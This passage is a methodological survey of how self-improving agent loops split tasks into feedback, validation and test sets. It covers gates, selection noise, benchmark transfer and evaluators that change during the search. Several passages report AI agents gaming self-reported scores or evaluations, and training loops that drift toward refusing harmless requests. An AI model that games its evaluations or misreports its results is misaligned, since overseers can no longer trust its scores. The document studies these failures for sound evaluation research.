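One search can produce both results that need a held-out set and results that don't. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool that Hu and Tang tested, which improves prompts by having a language model read failures. In one experiment, its developers deliberately used the same tasks for feedback and validation, because they wanted the best kernel for each task. Kernels are small programs that run on specialised chips. On one AMD chip, average use of the vector unit rose from 4.25% to 30.52%. The owner of those kernels can measure them directly, without a held-out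 set. But the search also produced a single prompt that reached 26.85% on the same tasks, and anyone who wanted to use it for other kernels would have to test it on tasks that the search hadn't used.

### When the tasks stand for other work

The owner of the Python agent cares about bugs that nobody has reported yet. Changes written to solve the feedback tasks have an advantage on those tasks, so tasks that the agent hasn't read give a fairer comparison.

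*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes a loop based on such a comparison. Its agent, RSEA, is a fixed language model whose prompt includes a strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. In each round, the agent attempts the feedback tasks, rewrites this text based on the results, and attempts separate validation tasks with the new text.

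The loop keeps a working text and a best text. Each rewrite starts from the working text and replaces it if the rewrite scores at least as well on validation. The rewrite replaces the best text only if it beats the highest validation score so far. The best text starts empty, which leaves the base agent, a simple design called ReAct that alternates between reasoning and acting. If no rewrite beats the empty text, the loop returns the base agent unchanged.

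Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with several other methods, including two that add text to the prompt without a held-out check. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its notes as it works through the tasks, and Agent Workflow Memory collects procedures from successful attempts. The benchmarks below cover text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), customer service (τ-bench) and online shopping (WebShop, scored from 0 to 1).

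| Method | Held-out gate | ALFWorld | τ-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (base agent) | – | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | No | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |
| RSEA | Yes | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |

On WebShop, every rewrite lowered RSEA's validation score, so the loop returned the base agent. The difference between 0.437 and 0.429 is therefore variation between runs of the same agent. Dynamic Cheatsheet had no such fallback and lost about two-thirds of the base agent's score.

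Nguyen and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the gate is what makes this kind of self-improvement safe. Like Dynamic Cheatsheet, Agent Workflow Memory has no gate, but it did best on both τ-bench and WebShop. Dynamic Cheatsheet also differs from RSEA in what it writes and when, so the missing gate may not be the only reason it collapsed.

The same paper includes a more controlled test, which reran RSEA on ALFWorld but selected the text by its score on the feedback tasks. The chosen text scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test. With the held-out gate, RSEA scored 67.3% on the test, and the base agent scored 63.6%. The gate made almost no difference to the quality of the agent, at least on a benchmark where the rewrites were helping anyway. But without a separate test, the owner would have overestimated the agent's score by 33 points. Running RSEA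 on WebShop without the gate would settle the gate's value, but the ablation covers only ALFWorld.

The fallback also protects the owner only to the extent that the validation set is representative. On τ-bench, RSEA solved 24 of 60 tasks and the base agent solved 25. That difference could easily be due to chance, but no rule applied to validation tasks can guarantee the result on other tasks.

### What a poor final choice costs

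A search can find a good candidate and then fail to select it. Researchers have measured the resulting loss on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which an agent builds models and earns medals according to its rank. The agent sees validation scores while it works, but its medal depends on its score on the competition's test data.

*AIRA_2* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which Toledo and colleagues chose final submissions from the agents' existing solutions by test score instead of validation score. This raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody could select by test score in a real competition, but the result shows that the agents had often built a better solution than the one they submitted.

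The figure is an upper limit on what better selection could recover from those candidates. Choosing the highest test score also favors candidates that got lucky on the test data, so some of the 9 to 13 points would probably vanish on a further set. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to make the final choice. *ScienceFlow* (2026) notes that the gap can also misdirect the search, so the best solution may never appear among the candidates.

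An owner can deal with the self-reported scores by running the evaluator outside the agent. The double use of the validation set is harder to avoid. That would require another set, reserved for choosing among a few finalists and large enough to tell them apart.

### How GEPA and Evo-Bench divide their tasks

GEPA splits the available tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, which it calls the Pareto set. *AdaGEPA* (2026) sets out one step of the search in detail:

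1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from those that hold the best score on at least one validation task. The more tasks a prompt leads, the higher its chance.
2. The parent attempts a small batch of feedback tasks. A language model reads the attempts, scores and comments, and rewrites one part of the prompt.
3. The new prompt attempts the same batch. If its average score isn't higher than the parent's, GEPA drops it.
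4. A prompt that passes attempts the whole validation set and joins the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. The model that rewrites prompts never sees the validation questions or answers, as *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) states explicitly for its own use of GEPA. But the validation scores influence which prompts the model rewrites. A prompt with a poor average can be chosen for rewriting if it solves one validation task that no other prompt solves.

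Using per-task scores this way seems to help. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues on four benchmarks, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average, against 6.1 for a version that always built on the prompt with the best average. It also takes many attempts, most of which GEPA uses for validation. By the time it found its best prompt, it had learned from only 79 to 737 attempts per benchmark.

The acceptance test in step 3 uses feedback tasks, and *Beneath the Surface* (2026) stresses this when contrasting GEPA with a method that tests candidates on other tasks. The test is also very rough. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used batches of three tasks. If tasks are pass or fail and the parent solves half of them, a rewrite that is no better will still beat it on three tasks about 34% of the time, while a rewrite that solves 60% will beat it only 44% of the time.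 The test saves money because many candidates are never run on the validation set, but it rejects more than half of these ten-point improvements.

A system can choose a worse prompt than the one it started with even when it validates on separate tasks. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts. On IFBench, a benchmark for following instructions, the prompt this variant chose for a small Qwen model scored 28.2% on the test set, compared with 36.9% for the starting prompt. Without a sealed test set, an owner could easily have put the worse prompt into use.

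Evo-Bench addresses a different weakness, namely validation tasks that respond to changes differently from the test tasks. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, set out to measure how well language models improve a scaffold. They gathered 2,329 tasks from five benchmarks, covering web search, office work and general agent tasks, and ran 12 different scaffolds on all of them. For each task $x$, they then calculated

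$$\mathrm{Sens}(x) = \mathrm{corr}\big(m_h(x),\; Q_h^{(-x)}\big),$$

where $m_h(x)$ is the score of scaffold $h$ on the task and $Q_h^{(-x)}$ is its average on all the other tasks. The correlation runs over the 12 scaffolds. A high value means that better scaffolds tend to do better on this task. A value of zero or below means that the task says nothing useful about scaffold quality, and the researchers removed those tasks.

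They sorted the rest into bands of difficulty, took the most sensitive tasks from each band, and split each band at random between validation and evaluation. The resulting 160 validation tasks and 448 evaluation tasks have a similar mix of difficulty, so an improvement on one set should also show up on the other, unless it depends on details of particular tasks.

A drawback of this procedure is that it selects evaluation tasks on which scaffolds matter most, and these are harder than average. On one source of office tasks, the 12 scaffolds averaged 0.80 on all tasks but 0.50 on the selected ones. The best model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the evaluation score from 29.7 to 46.3. Its scaffold would probably gain less on an ordinary sample of the same work.

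Evo-Bench lets the model read the results and logs of the 160 validation tasks, so they also serve as the feedback set. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a validation score of at least 51.4 during its run, but its final scaffold scored 45.8 on the evaluation tasks. Adaptation to the validation tasks could explain part of that gap. Counting the last version instead of the best one could also explain part of it, since Huang and colleagues found that models often made harmful changes late in a run. Aligning the sets carefully makes such a gap easier to interpret but can't prevent it.

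### A gate with a proof

The gates in RSEA and GEPA are practical rules that don't guarantee anything about new tasks. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a stricter gate can provide a guarantee. The paper starts from what it calls the utility-learning tension, in which a system may accept a change because it improves the results so far, even though it makes the system so flexible that those results no longer predict performance on new tasks.

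VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of predictors as the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that label a number as positive or negative by the sign of a degree-$d$ polynomial can fit any labels on $d+1$ points. If the system may keep raising the degree, it can eventually fit any data, including random labels.

The proposed gate accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

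$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau), \qquad H_{\text{new}} \subseteq \mathcal{G}_K \ \text{ with }\ \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_K) \le K.$$

Here $\hat{R}_V$ is the error rate on the validation set, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the predictors before and after the change. $H_{\text{new}}$ is the set of predictors the changed system chooses from. The left-hand condition requires the validation error to fall by a margin. The right-hand condition requires every predictor in $H_{\text{new}}$ to belong to a family $\mathcal{G}_K$, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K$.

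The capacity limit is what makes the validation margin meaningful. Because the family is limited, there is an $\varepsilon_V$ such that, with high probability, the validation error of every predictor in it lies within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error $R$. For an accepted change it follows that

$$R(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) + \varepsilon_V \le \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - \varepsilon_V - \tau \le R(h_{\text{old}}) - \tau.$$

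Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, however many changes the loop tries. The researchers also bound how far the final predictor can be from the best one in its class. They prove that the family the system can reach must have limited VC dimension, because otherwise no amount of data guarantees learning for every possible distribution of tasks.

The proof assumes that training and validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the system always picks the predictor with the lowest training error. The owner must fix the family, the limit and the margins before looking at the validation set. Anyone who tunes them on validation results needs a fresh split or a mechanism designed for reuse. An appendix extends this requirement to loops where validation results shape the proposed changes, as they do in many loops. The system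 must also be unable to weaken the gate.

For a scaffold around a language model, the bound is far too loose to use directly. The error margin shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta_V))/n}$, where $\delta_V$ is the allowed probability of failure and $n$ is the number of validation tasks. With $K = 10$, $\delta_V = 5\%$, 60 tasks and a constant factor of 1, $\varepsilon_V$ is 47 points, so a candidate would have to lead by more than 93 points. Lowering the required lead to 10 points would take about 5,200 tasks. The VC dimension of such a scaffold is also unknown, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate is only as reliable as the stand-in used to measure capacity.

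A validation gate works better when the owner also restricts what can change. For example, capping the length of the instructions or banning notes about named projects limits capacity crudely, though it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

### Dividing 300 tasks

Suppose the owner of the Python agent now has 300 bugs. The owner has to decide which bugs must stay together before deciding how many go into each set. *GDPevo* (2026) warns that nearly identical training and test tasks can reward memorisation, while unrelated ones give the system nothing useful to learn. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* handled this by grouping questions by source article and assigning each whole group to a feedback set of 24 tasks, a validation set of 24 or a test set of 500.

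If the agent will work on new projects, all the bugs from any one project belong in the same set. If it will keep working on the same projects, splitting the bugs by date, with the latest in the test set, is closer to how it will be used.

The table compares three divisions, assuming that the agent starts by fixing half the bugs and that the two versions being compared get different results on 20% of them. The last row shows the precision the owner would get by keeping all 300 tasks in one set.

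| Feedback / validation / test | Failures to read at the start | Standard error on validation | 95% margin on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 90 / 150 | 30 | 4.7 points | ±7.2 points |
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 50 | 4.5 points | ±8.8 points |
| 30 / 150 / 120 | 15 | 3.7 points | ±8.0 points |
| All 300 for every purpose | 150 | 2.6 points | ±5.1 points |

The margin in the last row covers only the chance error in a fresh sample, so that row may not be the best choice even though it looks like it. Reuse adds error that can be much larger, as the 33-point gap in RSEA's ablation shows.

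A reasonable default is 60 tasks for generating proposals, 90 for validation and 150 for testing. Thirty failures with full logs are plenty for the first few rounds of proposals. The validation set has to be reused many times. The test set is the largest because it is used only once, and even with 150 tasks, a claimed gain of less than about seven points would be hard to defend.

Keeping each project's bugs together reduces the precision further. If each project supplies ten bugs, and the changes in results for any two bugs from the same project have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ and the test margin widens from 7.2 to 9.9 points. Using more projects with fewer bugs each would narrow the margin more than adding bugs from the same projects.

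A total of 300 tasks leaves little room for an additional set for choosing among finalists. Thirty tasks taken from the validation set would give a standard error of 8.2 points, which is too large to tell two good agents apart. The owner does better to choose using all 90 validation tasks and accept that the choice may be slightly wrong.

The sealed test can show that one agent improved, but not that the loop would succeed again. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran seven improvement methods repeatedly and found that separate runs of the same method often produced agents of different quality. In the papers they surveyed, new methods typically led their strongest competitor by 3.4 points. They estimate that detecting a lead of that size reliably would take about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. This variation between runs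 matters to someone choosing between two loops, but an owner who only wants to use the resulting agent can ignore it.

### What a gate costs in good changes

With 90 validation tasks, any gate will reject some real improvements. The table below gives approximate rates for a single comparison, again with 20% disagreement. The lead is the number of extra bugs the candidate must fix.

| Required lead | Worthless changes accepted | Five-point gains rejected | Ten-point gains rejected |
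|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bug | 45% | 17% | 2% |
| 5 bugs | 14% | 50% | 14% |
| 8 bugs | 4% | 76% | 36% |

The eight-bug gate is close to the usual 5% significance level, and it rejects three out of four changes that would each have added five points. If one candidate in five is such a gain and the rest are worthless, real gains make up about 31% of the changes the one-bug gate accepts and 61% of those the eight-bug gate accepts. But the one-bug gate accepts more than three times as many real gains.

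The owner can apply different acceptance standards to different changes. A low standard is enough for an instruction that is easy to remove later, but a change to how the agent deletes files should meet a high one.

The rates get worse when the candidates differ less. Zeng and colleagues built a pool of 100 skills, short pieces of written advice for an agent, and ran each one 8 to 15 times on each of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks to establish its quality. A single run per task then identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The selection rules from GEPA and another method, with two runs per task, were right 48.6% of the time. Better skills did exist, but the evaluations were too noisy to find them. In a separate pool, the best of 100 skills for each task scored more than three points above what luck alone would produce.

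Besides adding tasks or repeating runs, the owner can ask for proposals that aim for larger gains, since a gate that misses half of all five-point gains catches most ten-point gains.

### When to refresh the sets

If the owner resumes the loop after seeing a disappointing test result, the next claim needs new test tasks. The old tasks can move into the validation or feedback set.

The validation set lasts longer, but it needs new tasks in a few cases. One is when the owner changes the gate after seeing results, such as by lowering the required lead because nothing has passed for a week. Another is when the agent fixes at least 83 of the 90 validation bugs, because a candidate must fix eight more to pass the gate and at most seven remain. Harder bugs would restore some room for improvement, but the validation set would no longer represent ordinary work, so the test set should keep its original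 mix. After replacing tasks, the owner has to score the current system again on the new ones, because its old score isn't comparable.

The feedback set is the easiest to refresh because the owner can add new failures whenever they turn up, as long as they don't come from projects in the other two sets. If the work changes, say from Python to Rust, all three sets need new tasks, since even a precise score on the old work wouldn't measure performance on the new work.

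## How the choice of benchmark shapes the improvement

A sealed test set from the same benchmark as the validation set shows whether a gain holds on more tasks of that kind. It can't show whether the gain depends on the benchmark's format or style, because the test tasks share them. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how much this matters. In both, AI agents researched how to train other models, so most of the loops were not strictly self-improvement. But as in self-improvement, the agents proposed changes, an evaluator scored them, and the agents built on those that scored well.

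### Several benchmarks for each failure

In the larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small language models out of ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), obeying jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing).

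For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each turn, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. The code was not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked it. The agent then trained the target model, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model. The agents proposed about 1,600 methods in all.

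Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. For benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. For example, closing 30%, 40% and 50% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 39%, while closing 60%, 60% and 0% gives zero, although the ordinary average is 40% in both cases.

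This rule changed what counted as progress. In a side experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agents could choose any examples, but their best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark and only 1% on another, for an overall score of 4.5%. Unrestricted agents closed 68% and 33% on the same benchmarks and scored 26% overall. On the first benchmark alone, fine-tuning would have looked like a success, and the agents would have had less reason to try anything else. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could vary.

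The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and received a result for each, but they never saw the test questions. They also knew that there was a further, held-out benchmark, but nothing else about it. The evaluator also tested general ability with samples from three public benchmarks: 300 questions from MMLU (academic knowledge), 200 problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), and 200 prompts from IFEval (following precise instructions). It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's on any of the three.

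Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap on the scored benchmarks. These are validation scores, and most are the best of 150 or more attempts, so the held-out results are better evidence. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark.

Some held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the held-out tasks involved agents using tools, a format absent from the scored benchmarks. For power seeking, the held-out tasks were other games from a collection the agents were already working on. For privacy, they were another part of a scored benchmark.

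Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a validation set for that choice. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

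The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The comparison therefore measures the value of feedback as well as the quality of the ideas.

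### What a single benchmark produced

To test whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues ran one team on prompt injection with a single scored benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so training had made the model worse on the second.

Selection bias can't explain a gain of 70.9%. If a benchmark has 200 examples, about the study's average, and the model starts at 50%, the best of 150 worthless methods would appear to gain about nine points, or 18% of the gap. The model really had improved at Open Prompt Injection, and testing it on a sealed set of further tasks from that benchmark would have confirmed this. More validation tasks of the same kind would not have helped either.

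That result came from one team and one winning method, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents. Each team received scores from only one benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three other measures, including the share of harmless requests the model still answered. For every team, one measure rose and two fell, and the average change across the three was within three percentage points of zero.

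In the main jailbreak run, the agents worked with HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and their top method improved the held-out score on StrongREJECT. The single-benchmark and multi-benchmark experiments also differ in team size, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, none of the four single-benchmark teams produced a broad improvement, while all ten multi-benchmark runs produced some gain outside the benchmarks they were scored on.

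The jailbreak teams also showed how a model can improve its score by becoming less useful. An extra gate rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without that gate, the loop would have selected for refusal, because the rejected methods closed more of the gap than the accepted ones (80.1% versus 28.6% on HarmBench, and 95.2% versus 43.1% on StrongREJECT). One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required 58%.

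Even with several benchmarks, the last gains in score may bring little real improvement. Chen and colleagues checked for two failures in four methods from different places on the leaderboard.

| Method's rank among those that passed the gates | Deception, Petri rating | Prompt injection, Petri rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
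| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower ratings are safer. The middle-ranked method had almost all of the winner's advantage, and for deception it did slightly better than the winner, though the difference could be due to chance. The weakest deception method scored positively on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit than no training. Four methods per failure are too few to show where the benefit levels off, but an owner could decide when to stop by auditing a few accepted versions to see whether the audit result is still improving.

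### Benchmark, model or scale

The earlier Anthropic study gives a more mixed picture of transfer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents how a strong model can learn from a weaker one. This problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered,

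$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's performance and $P_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels.

The agents worked on a dataset of chat replies, where the model had to predict which of two replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. After five days and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Some agents also gamed the evaluation, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

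The researchers then applied two of the methods to new data, allowing changes only to settings such as learning rates. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

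Finally, they tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had recovered only 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. The result is therefore not direct evidence about the best method, which had recovered 0.97.

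The production test changed several things at once. The other transfer tests changed fewer, which helps to separate the possible causes.

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April study, mathematics | Data | 0.94 of the gap recovered |
| April study, code | Data | 0.47 of the gap recovered |
| August study, larger model from the same family (six failures) | Scale | Gain remained |
| August study, larger model from another family (four failures) | Model and scale | Gain remained |
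| April study, Claude Sonnet 4 | Data, model, scale and training system | No significant gain |

The drop from 0.97 to 0.47 has to come from the data, since both models stayed the same. In the August study, the researchers retrained larger models with the chosen methods and tested them on the held-out benchmarks. The gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times larger, including four cases where the model family also changed. At least for those methods, then, neither a moderate increase in scale nor a new model by itself eliminates the gains.

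Wen and colleagues suspect that the problem with Sonnet 4 was how they elicited the model's judgement. Their method needed the untrained model to show clear preferences between replies, but its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They asked only for a single-letter answer and didn't try letting the model reason first. Testing the same method on Sonnet 4 with the original chat data, and on the small models with the production data, would narrow down the cause.

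Owners can avoid this transfer problem by running the loop on the model they want to improve. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its production alignment training. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the loop had used Petri to score its attempts, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65% is the best of many validation scores, and the comparison covers only the ten failures the audit measured.

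### Judging the updates a loop proposes

A benchmark can rank systems correctly in general and still misjudge the changes that one loop proposes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, define a measure for this, which they call Improvement Fidelity. Let $\pi$ be the current system and $\pi'$ a proposed replacement. The verifier, which could be a benchmark or a simulator, gives each a score $v$. A system's true value $u$ also depends on the world in which it operates, $W_\pi$, and that world may react to the system. The apparent gain $a$ and the real gain $r$ are

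$$a = v(\pi') - v(\pi), \qquad r = u(\pi', W_{\pi'}) - u(\pi, W_{\pi}).$$

The fidelity error is the average disagreement between $a$ and $r$, $\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(a, r)]$. The loss $L$ can be the size of the difference or whether the signs disagree. The average is over $Q$, the distribution of updates that this loop proposes.

An example with eleven systems shows why $Q$ matters. Their true values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the verifier scores them all correctly except that it swaps the values 0.6 and 0.7. Its average error is only 0.018, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. But if the loop keeps proposing to replace the system whose true value is 0.7 with the one whose true value is 0.6, the verifier scores each replacement as a gain of 0.1 when it is actually a loss of 0.1. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the verifier's average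 error is.

A second source of error is the world's reaction to the improved system. Suppose the Python agent learns to submit fixes twice as fast, and its fixes pass the tests on past bugs. In use, the project's maintainers may fall behind, review changes hastily and approve more faulty fixes. Tests on past bugs can't detect this problem because those bugs were fixed before maintainers had to keep up with the faster agent. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of Leduc poker, a simplified card game, the share of apparent improvements that turned out to be harmful rose from 2.5% when opponents could adapt for one step to 51.7% when they could adapt for eight.

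A verifier's errors matter only if they change which candidate the loop selects. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every candidate, the selected candidate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, and the loop always selects a candidate that is truly better than all the others by more than $2\varepsilon$. Costly real-world checks are therefore most useful where candidates are close.

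Wang and colleagues' method, PIVOT-KG, allocates a small number of these checks. It first scores every candidate with the verifier that uses fewer resources. A statistical model, fitted to earlier cases where both the score and the true value were known, then estimates how far each score is likely to be from the truth. For each candidate, the method calculates how much a real check is expected to improve the final choice, divided by the resources the check would use. It checks the candidate with the highest result, updates its estimates for all candidates, and repeats until the budget runs out. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated improvement, or keeps the current system if no candidate seems better.

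For example, suppose the verifier predicts gains of 10, 9 and −20 points for three candidates, and its errors are usually about five points. Checking either of the first two could easily change the choice, but hardly any result from checking the third could make it the winner.

Wang and colleagues measured the regret of each choice, meaning how much worse it was than the best available option. They compared PIVOT-KG with random selection of the candidates to check. The units differ between environments, so only values in the same row of the table are comparable.

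| Environment | Checks | Regret, random | Regret, PIVOT-KG | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.014 to 0.064 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.000 to 0.006 |
| Melting Pot, long adaptation | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | −0.784 to 3.401 |
| Melting Pot, short adaptation | 5 | 1.035 | 1.610 | −1.042 to −0.180 |
| HighwayEnv, first version | 1 | 0.0492 | 0.0718 | −0.0439 to −0.0008 |
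| HighwayEnv, eight candidates | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0300 to 0.0474 |

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games, and HighwayEnv simulates driving among cars that react. The method clearly helped in Leduc poker and in the redesigned driving test. Elsewhere it made little difference, had an unclear effect, or did harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that targeted checks help only when the error is large enough to change the choice and the checks are precise enough to correct it.

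The case for worrying about the problem is stronger than the case for this remedy. In 51 of 90 test cases across the two poker games and Melting Pot, the verifier's top choice was not among the options that were actually best. But these environments deliberately include opponents that react, and even the resource-intensive checks were simulations, so this result is weak evidence of how often a coding benchmark would mislead its users.

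### Evaluators that change during the search

If a fixed benchmark has blind spots, one response is to let the evaluator improve as well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) extends the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine in this way. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

The machine's archive contains programs with several roles, such as a coder and a code reviewer. The machine divides the search into epochs. During an epoch, one reviewer stays fixed and grades every coder's work, while the search develops rival reviewers. The machine scores all reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as code changes that human maintainers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it scores better on the anchor.

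The comparison uses a cautious estimate so that a rival can't win on a few lucky results. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the machine takes a low quantile of the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$, which describes the plausible success rates. At the 5th percentile, a reviewer with 6 correct out of 10 gets an estimate of about 35%, the same as one with 27 out of 60.

Iacob and colleagues compared the machine with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the machine's coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, while the fixed search's coder passed 75.0%. The lead was smaller on Polyglot, at 71.7% to 69.9%. Both searches had real test results for the coder, so the reviewer supplied a signal in addition to those results. The reviewer may also have helped indirectly, because 83% of the accepted code changes in the DeepSWE run affected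 parts that it shared with the coder.

The same framework can change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In the robot experiment from *Hyperagents*, Iacob and colleagues added a growing obstacle to the walking robot's path during the search. All five searches produced a robot that jumped in the final test, compared with three of five searches on the original task. The average test score rose from 0.306 to 0.365.

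For tasks without an objective benchmark, the gains are harder to interpret. When the machine evolved a system to write scientific papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed search at about the same cost. But one of the four reviewers came from the machine's own search, and no human read the papers. The strictest outside reviewer's acceptance rate rose only from 1% to 2%.

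In proof writing, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Without the machine's own grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. The pipeline also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of attempts compared with 48.3% for the agent.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can, however, correct a known bias in its evaluators. The fixed search had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The machine collects AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer accepted and gives later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 80% of the human-written papers, somewhat fewer than the more lenient reviewer did.

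Replacing the evaluator also makes the search harder to follow. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 30 of a writer's 60 papers, and a stricter replacement accepts 10 of another 40. The combined acceptance rate is 40%, which matches neither the first reviewer's 50% nor the second's 25%. The machine therefore erases every result that depended on the old reviewer and grades old work again when needed. A writer's recorded score can then fall even though the writer hasn't changed.

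Scores from different epochs are comparable only when there is a fixed standard to measure against. Coding agents have tests and reviewing agents have labelled cases, but agents that write papers or proofs have neither. For these, the system can identify only the best agent within each epoch, so Iacob and colleagues had to compare the winners afterwards with a separate panel. An owner who lets the evaluator change still needs a fixed standard to show progress, and the claim of progress is only as reliable as that standard.

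### Losses outside the score

A loop can also damage abilities that its score leaves out or its checks measure too roughly. In the August study, IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The ability check passed them all because, with 200 prompts, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that passing the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

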